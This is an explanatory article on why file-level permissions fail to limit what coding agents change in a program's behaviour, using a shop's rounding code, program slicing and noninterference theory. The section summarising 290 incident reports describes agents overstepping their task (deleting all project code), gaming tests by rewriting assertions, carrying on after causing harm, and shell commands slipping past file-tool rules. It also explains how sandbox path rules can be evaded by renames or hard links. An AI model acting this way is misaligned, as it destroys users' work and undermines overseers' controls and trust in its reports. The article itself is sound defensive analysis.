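# Why file-level permissions fail to bound the semantic effects of coding agents

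## What does a file-level permission stop a coding agent from doing?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a repository and runs commands in it. The repository is the folder that holds a program's source code, settings and build scripts, usually with a history of earlier versions kept by a tool such as Git. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples of coding agents. A developer types a request, such as fixing the way a shop's website rounds discounts. The agent then searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program to check the edits, and continues until it reports that it has finished.

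A language model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, carries out its actions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes a loop in which the harness passes a request to the model, performs the actions in the reply, returns the results and repeats. The harness also controls which actions are allowed, often by file. A file-level permission is a rule that specifies, by path, which files an agent may read, create, change or delete. The files that the agent may change during a task form its writable set.

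A small writable set is easy to configure and check, but it may not limit what the agent can do to the program, because a program's text is different from its behaviour. The text is the characters in the files, and a behaviour is something that people can observe the program do, such as the output it gives for an input. The size of a change to the text is a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. Rewriting a long comment changes no behaviour, while turning `<` into `<=` adds a single character and may alter the bill of every customer who orders exactly ten items.

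Developers check behaviour with tests, code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. They call it a regression when a change breaks a behaviour that worked before. Tests reveal regressions only in the behaviours they exercise.

### One edit, from the model to the disk

Suppose the shop's repository contains `pricing.py` and `invoice.py`, and the developer has put only `pricing.py` in the writable set. The model reads the code, finds the faulty line and replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to the harness. In Anthropic's text editor tool, a call to replace text contains the file's path, the old text and the new text. The call itself changes nothing on disk, so Joshi treats the model as untrusted and its reply as a request that the harness may refuse.

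The harness now compares the path with its rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that make the harness ask the user, then allow rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The path in the call may be a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, so Claude Code checks both the path and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. If the call passes, the harness confirms that the path still leads to the approved location, replaces the old text with the new and returns the result to the model.

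A file-level permission allows or blocks an edit based only on the file's path, even though the same call contains the new text. A rule that allows edits to `pricing.py` therefore allows both a correct fix to the rounding and a line that doubles every price.

The agent can also reach the files by asking the harness to run a shell command. The operating system executes the command as a separate process, which can open `invoice.py` without any edit call. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's users, warns that a control on either edit calls or shell commands does not automatically cover the other.

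### Instructions, tool rules and operating-system limits

The weakest restriction is a sentence in the prompt. Explyt's *Permissions and safety*, a help page for a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, says that asking "don't change these files" describes an intention but configures nothing. Anthropic likewise says that prompts and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads, shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness permits.

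A rule on the harness's own file tools restricts the agent as long as it uses those tools. Explyt's *Edit Scope* is about as close as a product comes to "edit only these files". The user attaches files or folders to the chat and marks them, and the agent can then change only those. It can still read the rest of the project, and it cannot create a new file even inside a marked folder. LangChain's library for building agents, Deep Agents, also offers path rules, but by default it allows any operation on a path that no rule matches. LangChain acknowledges that path rules cannot contain an agent that has a shell. In some mixed set-ups that include a shell, the library raises an error if a developer writes a path rule it cannot enforce.

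Claude Code's tool rules also cover shell file commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, and the files to which shell redirections send a command's output. They don't cover a Python script that opens a file itself, so a script can still get round a rule against reading that file. UT Austin's 2026 lecture slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, give `cat` as the standard way to do this, but that example is out of date if Anthropic's current description is correct.

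To close that gap, a harness needs help from the operating system. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how OpenAI did this for Codex. The harness launches each command with reduced rights, and every process that the command starts inherits them. On Windows, a write then succeeds only if both the user account running the command and a special identity created for the sandbox have permission to write to the location. OpenAI grants this identity write access to the working folder and any other folders the user has listed. The same checks apply whether the write comes from an editor, a test runner or a script four steps removed from the original command. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in locked-down environments, a refused write reaches the agent as an ordinary system error, much as if the disk were read-only.

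What a file-level permission covers depends on the product. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the commands that inherit Codex's limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that assigns each path "read", "write" or "deny", where "write" includes creating, renaming and deleting. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox that is off by default and doesn't cover Claude Code's own editing tools. A Claude Code user who wants one boundary around everything has to turn on the sandbox and restrict the editing tools separately.

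| Mechanism | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code path rules (Anthropic) | Built-in file tools, recognised file commands, redirection targets | Programs that open files themselves |
| Claude Code sandbox (Anthropic) | Shell commands and all processes they start | Built-in file tools, hooks (commands the user sets to run at fixed moments), local servers that supply extra tools |
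| Codex permission profiles (OpenAI) | Sandboxed commands on the user's machine | App connectors, servers that supply extra tools, browser use, cloud sessions, commands the user approves to run outside |
| Deep Agents path rules (LangChain) | Seven built-in tools that list, read, search, write, edit and delete | Custom tools, tools from outside servers, shell execution |
| Explyt Edit Scope (Explyt) | The agent's edits to files | Reading; terminal commands have a separate setting |

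By default, coding agents can also usually write to much more than a single file. The Claude Code sandbox and Codex's standard mode make the whole working folder writable, except for a few configuration paths that the vendors protect. A developer who wants to limit writes to one file has to configure that limit.

### Where file permissions earn their keep

A path rule is the right tool when any access to a file would do the harm. Reading a password is the clearest case, because nobody can undo it. OpenAI's example profile leaves a project writable but denies access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers commonly keep keys and passwords. Path rules can also prevent deletion. When an agent asks Deep Agents to delete a folder, the library checks the folder and everything inside it, and refuses the whole operation if a rule protects any part, so the agent cannot delete a protected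 file by deleting its folder.

A less obvious use of file permissions is to stop an agent from changing tests to fit its code. Explyt lets a developer list paths that the agent may read but not write, and suggests including tests. This indirectly protects the code's behaviour, but only the behaviour that the tests check.

File permissions also make review shorter. Explyt advises users to review the list of changed files when the agent finishes, along with the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text. If the agent can write to only one file, that list has at most one entry. Explyt cautions that its review window covers file edits, and that it does not guarantee it can undo a command's changes to a database or an outside system.

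### What 290 reports of file misuse contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how much of this protection agents need. The team collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their file access across 13 harnesses. Most were GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a flaw that had not yet hurt anyone. The team developed the labels by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its output by hand.

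The reports are good evidence of what the failures look like, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. People do not file a report when nothing happens, and the 97 reports about Claude Code may mostly reflect how many people use it. Among the 207 cases of actual or demonstrated harm, overwriting made up 44%, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Harm outside the project folder was involved in 42% of the reports. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

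Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many reports in more than one group. Several of the subcategories correspond to the layers of restriction. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working context when condensing a long conversation. In 77, shell commands bypassed the rules on the built-in file tools. In another 41, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work such as builds and test suites, which pushed users to switch it off, or failed to protect the files inside its boundary. Users contributed mainly by approving everything automatically (80 reports).

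In the largest group of model failures, 130 reports, the model's actions did not match what the user wanted. In 50 of these, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Some agents changed test assertions to make the tests pass without fixing the faulty code, which Explyt's locked tests prevent.

Amp, the maker of another coding agent, argues in *How We Think About Permissions* that restrictions on editing are unnecessary because Git makes wrong edits easy to undo, and that an agent that loses a file tool will look for a way to do the same thing in the shell. The 77 reports are consistent with the point about the shell. Git does make an edit easy to undo if the developer has committed the latest version of the file and someone notices the mistake. It does not help with uncommitted work, files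 outside the repository, or files the developer has told Git to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. Of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss.

YoloFS, a proposed remedy, works in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can make the changes permanent.

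To test YoloFS, the researchers built 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines. In each, they asked Claude Code, running claude-sonnet-4-6, to do a routine job such as checking code style, using a command that also secretly did damage. The harmful operation was visible in a readable script in three projects. In the others, it was hidden behind chains of scripts or inside compiled programs without source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask the user in one. With YoloFS, it detected the damage without being prompted to look for it and restored the earlier state in 8 of the 11. On 112 ordinary file tasks, the success rate was about the same with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%), and the average number of user decisions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

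In the three misses, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, an installation script overwrote two settings files, and a repair tool reset the project's configuration. Each time, the agent had an accurate list of the affected files but accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. The changes were only staged, so the user could still reject them, but the user would have to know what the new settings do, and a list of changed files doesn't show that. The eight successes were easier in this respect, because when a style checker deletes source files, the list is enough to reveal the problem.

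### The exact guarantee

What a file-level permission guarantees fits on one line. Call the writable set *W*. For each file *f*, let *T*(*f*) be its text before the agent starts and *T′*(*f*) its text when the agent stops, and count "no such file" as a possible value, so that creation and deletion are covered too. Then

*T′*(*f*) = *T*(*f*) for every file *f* outside *W*.

This holds only if the check covers every way the agent can write, no other person or program changes the files in the meantime, and each path keeps leading to the file the developer meant. A rule on file tools fails the first condition if the agent also has an unrestricted shell. Joshi points out that a sandbox rule matches a file's path, not its identity, so it can miss a protected file when a command renames the file, moves the folder above it, or reaches it through a hard link (a second name that someone gave it earlier).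 A sound rule therefore also has to block renaming or moving the protected path and its parent folders.

The guarantee also ends when the agent stops running. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and start-up files written inside the sandbox may run later outside it. If the developer later runs a build script that the agent altered, the script has the developer's full rights and can rewrite `invoice.py` after all.

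Under those conditions, the text of files outside the writable set doesn't change. The equation doesn't limit the new text of `pricing.py`, and it has no term for what the program does when it next runs.

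## Why can an edit to one permitted file change behaviour elsewhere?

Code in one file can use code in another. For example, a shop's invoice and refund code both need to round money, so programmers usually write the rounding rule once, in a shared file, to avoid having to correct it in two places when it changes. An agent that edits the shared file can then change how several other files behave without changing their text.

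### A rounding rule that two files share

Suppose the shop's repository contains this `money.py`:

```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_EVEN

CENT = Decimal("0.01")

def round_money(amount):
    return amount.quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_HALF_EVEN)
```

`Decimal` is Python's type for exact decimal numbers, and `quantize` rounds a `Decimal` to a given number of places. Both `invoice.py` and `refund.py` import `round_money` to round the amounts they compute. According to the Python documentation's *decimal* page, half-even rounding takes a tie (an amount exactly halfway between two cents) to the cent value whose last digit is even, while half-up rounding takes it away from zero.

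The developer asks the agent to switch invoices from half-even to half-up rounding, and makes only `money.py` writable. The agent replaces `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` with `ROUND_HALF_UP`, so an invoice for 2.125 now comes to 2.13 instead of 2.12, as the developer wanted. But refunds also depend on the rounding in `money.py`, so they change even though `refund.py` has not been edited. When the shop gives back half of 4.25, it now refunds 2.13 instead of 2.12. Ten thousand such refunds cost the shop 100.00 more than before.

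| Amount | Half-even | Half-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.124 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2.125 | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| 2.135 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 2.145 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

The change is easy to miss. For amounts with three decimals, the two modes give different results only when the last digit is 5 and the digit before it is even, which is one amount in 20. A test that uses ten random three-decimal amounts has about a 60% chance of including none where the results differ.

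The permission also prevents the right fix in this case. `invoice.py` calls `round_money` without naming a mode, and the agent is not allowed to change that call. Any edit to `money.py` that changes the invoices therefore changes the refunds too, unless `round_money` checks which file called it, which most reviewers would reject. Write access to `invoice.py` as well would allow a narrower change, because the agent could give `round_money` an optional mode and pass half-up only from the invoice code, leaving the refunds unchanged.

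### The semantic effect of an edit

To state the problem exactly, call the program *P* before the agent starts and *P′* when it stops. Let *x* be a history: every request the program has received since it started, together with anything else from outside that can influence it, such as stored data, the clock and random numbers. Write *P*(*x*) for what an observer sees in answer to the last request in *x*, and count "no answer" as a possible value. Each history picks out one behaviour, and the semantic effect of the edit is the set of behaviours that differ:

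Δ(*P*, *P′*) = { *x* : *P*(*x*) ≠ *P′*(*x*) }.

The task allows a set *S* of behaviours to change. The edit stayed within scope if Δ(*P*, *P′*) is a subset of *S*. In the shop, *S* contains the histories that end with a request for an invoice. A history that ends with a refund of 2.125 is in Δ(*P*, *P′*) but not in *S*, so the edit went out of scope.

Whether an edit changes behaviour elsewhere depends on what we count as behaviour. If response times count, an edit that slows invoice processing can affect refunds waiting behind invoices in the same queue. *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020) treats performance dependences as separate from correctness dependences.

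A file-level permission guarantees that the text outside the writable set *W* is the same in *P* and *P′*, but it doesn't limit Δ. Two edits to `money.py` can both satisfy this guarantee and have opposite effects. If every run of the shop's program loads the file, adding a line at the top that ends the process changes every behaviour, while adding a comment there changes none.

### Two edits to the same file

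A developer who has seen the refunds change might make `invoice.py` the only writable file instead. Suppose that this time `round_money` doesn't name a mode and simply returns `amount.quantize(CENT)`. Python then takes the mode from the current context, a set of arithmetic settings that all code in the same thread shares. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a process can run side by side.) The default mode is half-even. The agent could write this:

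```python
def invoice_total(amount):
    with localcontext(rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP):
        return round_money(amount)
```

or this:

```python
def invoice_total(amount):
    getcontext().rounding = ROUND_HALF_UP
    return round_money(amount)
```

Both versions produce the right invoices. The `localcontext` version restores the old setting when the block ends, but the `getcontext` version leaves half-up rounding on. Every later refund in that thread then rounds half-up too, even though `refund.py` never imports `invoice.py`. The Python documentation recommends changing settings through `getcontext` for most applications.

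The damage depends on the order of events, which is why *x* has to be a whole history. A refund of 2.125 rounds to 2.12 if the thread hasn't yet handled an invoice and to 2.13 if it has. Each thread has its own context, so a server that spreads requests over several threads can round the same refund differently depending on which thread handles it. A test that only computes refunds will pass because it never handles an invoice first.

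To find what an edit may affect, programmers often draw a dependence graph, which has an arrow from each part of a program to every part it can influence. In the old program's graph, arrows lead from the context to `round_money` and from there to both invoices and refunds. The old `invoice.py` uses the context without changing it, so no path leads from `invoice.py` to `refund.py`. A tool that follows the arrows from `invoice.py` in this graph will therefore predict that only invoices can change. The `getcontext` edit adds an arrow from `invoice.py` to the context, which creates a path to refunds.

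Checking only the new program fails when an edit removes a dependency between files. If the old `invoice.py` had set the mode for the whole program and the agent deleted that line, refunds would change, but the new program would contain no path from `invoice.py` to `refund.py` to explain the change.

### When a file permission would be enough

A file-level permission does bound the semantic effect if no behaviour outside *S* depends on *W*, in either *P* or *P′*. For any history *x* outside *S*, each program's answer can be traced back through everything that influenced it, including whatever decided which statements ran. If neither trace includes text from *W*, both programs compute the answer from the same text and history, so *P*(*x*) = *P′*(*x*). Influence must also count a line in *W* that overwrites a value or loops forever before the program can answer.

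A stricter condition involves only the old program. If *P*, given *x*, never opens, runs or looks for a file in *W*, then *P′* will behave exactly as *P* does, because the two runs can diverge only where they touch something the agent changed. A refund service that runs as a separate process, from its own files and with its own stored data, meets this condition for an edit to `invoice.py`. The shop's single process doesn't, because it has already loaded `invoice.py` when it answers a refund request.

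The developer can't tell from a path rule whether either condition holds. Half of the broader condition concerns *P′*, which doesn't exist yet when the developer sets the permission. To rule out the `getcontext` edit in advance, the developer would need a language that restricts what new code can reach, as capability-safe languages do.

### Six routes out of a file

Compiler designers worked out much of the vocabulary for these influences. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren) represents two kinds of dependence in a single graph. An operation has a data dependence on another if it may use a value the other produced, and a control dependence if the other determines whether it runs. In real programs, both kinds cross file boundaries in several ways.

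The most obvious way an edit changes behaviour in another file is through a function call. `refund.py` calls `round_money`, so its results change when `round_money` changes. The call can also be indirect. If `refund.py` calls a tax function in a third file, and that function calls `round_money`, the edit still affects refunds, even though the third file is unchanged and contains no rounding rule.

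An edit can affect other files through stored data long after the edited function has finished. If one file stores a rounded amount in a database, another adds it to a monthly total, and a third compares that total with a limit, a change to the rounding can change the result of the comparison. A function can also affect other code by modifying data that its caller still uses. Suppose an agent edits a function in the permitted file so that it sorts the items in an order to find the most expensive one. If the function sorts the caller's list rather than a copy, a packing slip later printed from that list will show the items in a new order.

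An edit can also change which code runs in another file, even when all the values are correct. Suppose the agent adds a check to `round_money` that raises an error for negative amounts, which is sensible for invoices. If `refund.py` passes refunds to `round_money` as negative amounts, every refund now raises an error there, and the later code that notifies the customer never runs.

Inheritance lets one class, a template for objects, reuse another's code. Suppose `money.py` defines a class `Payment` and `refund.py` defines `Refund` as a kind of `Payment`. A refund can then run methods (functions belonging to a class) defined only in `money.py`, so editing those methods changes how refunds behave, even if `refund.py` never calls them. Existing code in `refund.py` can also affect what the agent's new code does. If the agent adds a method called `fee` to `Payment`, and `Refund` already has an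 unrelated method with that name, Python will run `Refund`'s version whenever the new code calls `fee` on a refund.

When files share state, an edit to one can change how another behaves, even if neither file mentions the other. The decimal context is one example of shared state, and function names are another. One Python file can assign a new function to `money.round_money` while the program runs, and code that looks up that name afterwards gets the replacement. Some languages, such as C, offer even less protection. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) discusses a two-line C program that increments a counter on request. Any other C code in the same address space can overwrite the counter's memory, and the counter's own code can't prevent this.

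The last route is code that runs on import. When a process first imports a Python file, it executes every statement at the file's top level. If the agent puts the `getcontext` line at the top of `invoice.py` instead of inside the function, the setting changes as soon as the shop's program starts, before anyone requests an invoice. The change applies only to the importing thread. Threads that start later normally begin with Python's defaults, but if the `thread_inherit_context` flag is on, they copy the context of the thread that started them. So the same edit may change refunds on one server but not on another with identical files.

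An edit can affect other code through several of these routes at once, and the routes are hard to classify. Koppel and Jackson attribute some of the confusion to the word "dependence", which programmers use constantly but had never defined precisely. Their definition builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's philosophical account of causation, in which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would, in suitable circumstances, have changed the second.

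### Why no tool can compute the exact effect

No tool can compute Δ exactly for every pair of programs, though one that did would settle every question of scope. Rice's theorem, proved in 1951, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns only what programs do and some programs have it while others lack it. "Behaves exactly like *P*" is such a property.

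A strange edit to `money.py` shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent could choose any program *A* and rewrite `round_money` to first simulate *A* for as many steps as the amount has cents. The function then rounds half-up if *A* has finished by that point, and half-even otherwise. Every call ends, and anyone can find the amount of a particular refund by running the function.

If *A* never finishes, though, the function always rounds half-even and the edit has no effect. If *A* finishes after a million steps, half of the ties from 10,000.00 upwards round differently. A tool that could always determine whether an edit has an effect could therefore determine whether *A* ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. The edit touches only one permitted file, so limiting an agent to a few writable files doesn't make the problem easier.

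Testing every history is impractical, even though it is possible in principle because real computers have finite memory. Ten requests in a row, each for one of a million possible amounts, already give 10<sup>60</sup> histories.

The theorem rules out an exact method that works for all programs, but people can still work out what most individual edits do. Anyone who reads the shop's three files can state exactly what replacing `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` in `money.py` does. Tools can also give up exactness, as a safe analysis does when it reports every real effect but may include some that don't occur. Other tools accept only programs in a restricted form, or ask the programmer to supply a proof.

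According to Miller, a 1975 result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman shows that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design an access control system whose rules make it undecidable who might gain access to what. Miller points out that researchers often misread this result in a similar way, citing it as proof that nobody can ever calculate the answer for any system. Researchers have shown that the question can be decided for at least three actual protection systems.

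### What a protected file leaves unprotected

Security researchers recognised long before coding agents existed that restricting a program's access does not limit all of its effects. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs a service that somebody else wrote. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorised access, the service can still leak the customer's data to its owner or fail to do what its owner promised. Lampson called preventing leaks the confinement problem and devoted the note to it. He saw no general technical remedy for the second problem short of certifying the program.

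The shop's developer has the problem that Lampson set aside, since the agent edited only what it was allowed to edit and the refunds are still wrong. Lampson noted that wrong results leave evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. That evidence helps only if someone compares the results with the right ones, and a customer who receives a cent too much has no reason to complain.

The `getcontext` edit breaks one of Lampson's rules against leaks, which requires a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A procedure that uses no global variables or stored variables of its own satisfies this rule, but the edited `invoice_total` leaves its rounding mode behind for the next caller. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples range from shared files to the bill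 for the service and the load on the machine. The same doubt applies to any list of routes out of a Python file, including the six above.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned the idea of "no effect" into a definition. They model a system as a machine that has a state, accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it, and let ⟦*w*⟧<sub>*u*</sub> be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. For a group of users *G*, let *p*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) be the same sequence with all of that group's commands deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if

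⟦*w*⟧<sub>*u*</sub> = ⟦*p*<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*)⟧<sub>*u*</sub> for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

In plain words, as SRI, the institute where they worked, describes it, nothing that one party does can influence what the other sees afterwards.

The definition fits the shop well because Goguen and Meseguer count users' programs as part of the state, which makes an edit a command like any other. Let *G* contain only the agent, let *G′* be the customers who receive refunds, and let *w* be the edit to `money.py` followed by a request to refund 2.125. The customer sees 2.13 with the edit in the sequence and 2.12 without it, so the agent interferes with the customers. McLean later argued in *Security Models and Information Flow* that models of this type can treat causes properly only if they take programs as an explicit input. That step is hard to avoid with a coding agent, because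 the agent changes the program.

In the same model, lacking permission for a command only prevents that command from changing the state. A rule against editing `refund.py` therefore blocks edits to that file but does not restrict edits to `money.py`.

A file-level permission provides noninterference only for people who read the protected file. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands don't interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads from the file. A working path rule gives this protection to a reviewer who opens `refund.py`, but not to a customer who asks for a refund, because an edit to a permitted file can still change how the code in `refund.py` behaves.

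Noninterference is also a stronger requirement than a scope check, because it covers every sequence of commands and so every edit the agent could make. A scope check can run after the agent has finished and compare *P* with the one *P′* that exists. The two are still closely related. Cousot (2019) derives both an analysis of noninterference and program slicing from one definition of dependency. Program slicing finds the statements that a given statement can influence or that can influence it.

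Goguen and Meseguer also criticised methods that trace possible flows of information from one place to the next, then join the steps into chains, for leaving the analyst with many cases that can't occur. A developer who follows every arrow out of `money.py` will also have to consider many impossible cases.

### Permission and authority

Mark Miller distinguishes permission from authority, adapting earlier work by Matt Bishop and Lawrence Snyder. A permission allows a program to act on something directly. Authority covers all the effects a program can cause, whether directly or through other programs it is allowed to interact with. In Miller's example, Bob may not write to a system's password file, but Alice may, and she writes whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission to write to it. Similarly, the agent may not edit `refund.py`, but it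 can change the refunds by editing `round_money`, because `refund.py` pays out whatever that function returns.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file to show how programs come to hold so much authority. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to `cp`, so `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs access to nothing else.

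Python code mostly gets its authority the way `cp` does, by naming what it wants to use. `invoice.py` looks up the decimal context by name rather than having it passed in, and any other file in the process could do the same. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java and Smalltalk from their security model for a related reason, namely that variables shared across a whole program let its parts influence each other outside the connections the model tracks.

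Miller also sorts the questions a developer might ask by how hard they are to answer and whether the answer is safe to rely on. Four of the categories fit the shop:

| Miller's term | For an agent that may edit `money.py` | Effort to calculate | Safe to rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | The files it may write now | Trivial | No, misses indirect effects |
| Eventual authority | Everything it will really be able to affect | Intractable | Yes |
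| Behaviour-based bound on authority | What it could affect, given what some of the code is known to do | "Interesting" | Yes |
| Topology-based bound on authority | Everything that permitted connections could lead to | Easy | Yes, but often far too large |

Both bounds contain the eventual authority, so the agent cannot reach anything outside either bound. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) describes Miller's definitions as informal and proposes formal ones for a small object-oriented language.

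A writable set belongs in the table's top row, which is why it is easy to check but of little help with refunds. The easy bound in the bottom row is too broad. In an ordinary Python process, almost everything can reach almost everything else, so refunds fall inside the bound whichever file the agent may edit. A developer who relied on it would have to reject the harmless `localcontext` edit along with the harmful `getcontext` one. Telling those two apart requires analysing what the code does.

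## How much of a program can one edit affect?

Program slicing is the standard way to work out, from a program's text alone, which statements can influence which others. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) presents it mainly as a debugging aid. Someone who sees a wrong total on an invoice wants to read only the statements that could have produced it, and an earlier study had found that experienced programmers do this filtering in their heads. Slicing can also run in the other direction, from a statement to everything it may influence, which gives an estimate of how far an edit can reach.

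Weiser defines a slice relative to a slicing criterion (*i*, *V*), where *i* is a statement and *V* is a set of variables. A slice is what remains of the program after deleting statements that don't matter to the criterion. Whenever the original program finishes on an input, the slice must finish too, and the variables in *V* must have the same values each time the run reaches *i*. Every program is a slice of itself, so a slice is useful only if it is small.

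### Following the arrows

With a dependence graph, slicing becomes a matter of following arrows. The backward slice of a statement contains every statement from which some path of arrows leads to it, and the forward slice contains every statement that a path from it can reach. Both include the statement itself. Here is a fragment that the shop might use to bill an order:

```python
total = price * quantity            # 1
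weight = unit_weight * quantity     # 2
shipping = 5                        # 3
if total >= 50:                     # 4
    shipping = 0                    # 5
bill = total + shipping             # 6
```

Suppose the agent edits line 1. Lines 4 and 6 both read `total`, so they have a data dependence on line 1. Line 5 has a control dependence on line 4, which decides whether it runs, and line 6 may use the value that line 5 assigns. The forward slice of line 1 is therefore lines 1, 4, 5 and 6. It excludes line 3 because `shipping` starts at 5 whatever the total is.

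| Line | Forward slice | Backward slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Both columns contain 13 line numbers in total. The totals must match because line 6 is in the forward slice of line 1 exactly when line 1 is in the backward slice of line 6, so each such pair counts once in each column. If a tool slices from every statement, the average size is therefore the same in both directions (here 13/6 lines, or 36% of the fragment). A study of backward slices thus also provides evidence about how much of a program an edit can affect on average. The spread of sizes can still differ a lot between the two directions. In this fragment, the largest backward slice has five lines and the largest forward slice has four.

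### Why a slice is larger than the effect

The forward slice of line 1 contains the same four lines for edits with very different effects. If the agent swaps the factors and writes `quantity * price`, no behaviour changes. If it adds a cent to the total, every bill changes, but shipping changes only for orders that previously totalled at least 49.99 and less than 50. Slicing identifies where a changed value could matter, but not whether a particular edit changes the value or for which inputs.

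Slicers also follow paths that no run can take. `invoice.py` and `refund.py` both call `round_money`. A slicer that ignores calling context (which call led into a function) can follow an invoice amount into `round_money` and back out into `refund.py`. It then reports that the invoice amount can change a refund. No run can take that path, because a call always returns to the place that made it.

Some of the excess is unavoidable, because no algorithm can find the smallest slice for every program. Weiser proved this using a construction much like the simulated program in `round_money`.

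A traditional slice can be too small because Weiser's definition covers only inputs on which the original program finishes. *Program Slicing*, a later tutorial by Gallagher and Binkley, gives the example of an endless loop followed by the line `y = 2`. The slice for `y` is just that line, without the loop. An agent that put such a loop in front of the refund code would stop every refund, but a traditional forward slice from the loop would not include the refund code. Some slicers can include this kind of influence, but their slices are larger. A careful user also has to slice both the old program and the new one, because an edit can add an arrow that the old graph lacked, as the `getcontext` edit did.

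### About a third of the program

Weiser's measurements covered 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 executable statements each and took about 36 hours of processor time. For *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007), Binkley, Gold and Harman computed all the slices of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program.

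If we pick one statement to edit and another to watch, both at random, the slicer reports that the first may affect the second a little under one time in three. For a program of 136,000 lines, a third is about 45,000 lines, far more than anyone will read to check a one-line fix.

A poor slicer could inflate this figure. Binkley, Gold and Harman measured how slice size changed when they varied the method. Slices were 50% larger when the slicer ignored calling context, which would bring the average to about half the program, and 33% larger when it worked with whole functions instead of statements. Changing how it handled pointers, unused code and the fields of data structures had roughly a tenth as much influence. Those three choices therefore don't explain why the average slice is about a third of the program, though that third may still include many influences that never occur.

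Gallagher and Binkley summarise a case study that found a figure close to this one. Maule and colleagues examined which code a change to a database's structure would affect in a content management system of 78,133 lines, with 417 places that query the database. Slicing reduced the code they had to analyse from 191,173 instructions to 70,050, or 37% of the original. That slice covered hundreds of queries at once, so its size doesn't measure the effect of a single edit.

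### Clusters that move together

An average of a third could mean that every edit may affect about a third of the program, or that some edits may affect almost none of it and others almost all of it. Dependence clusters make the second pattern common. A dependence cluster is a set of statements that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, and to which no other statement can be added without breaking that rule.

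Every statement in a cluster can influence every other, so editing any of them may affect the whole cluster, and possibly code outside it. Researchers usually find clusters by looking for slices of the same size instead of comparing the slices' contents, a substitute that Gallagher and Binkley report is 99.5% accurate. They also report that 30 of 45 programs had a cluster containing at least 20% of the code. In one program, a single cluster contained 94% of the code, so restricting an agent to one file there would very probably still let it edit code in the cluster.

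A single statement can link the parts of a large cluster. For example, a switch statement chooses between several branches according to a value. If its branches call many functions, and each function can change which branch the switch chooses next, all those functions depend on one another, even if their tasks are unrelated. Without the switch, they might not depend on one another at all.

An agent could add such a statement in one small edit, and a cluster analysis run before the edit would give no warning. Some statements are outside the tangle, and decomposition slicing finds those used to compute only one variable.

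### What shows up when programs run

The slices so far are static, meaning a tool computes them without running the program. In *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs*, Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues instead computed slices from actual runs. They ran five open-source Java programs of 340 to 17,447 lines on 20 to 100 inputs each, and recorded every run with a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs). From each record they traced which lines had actually influenced which, then merged the results of all runs into what they call union slices.

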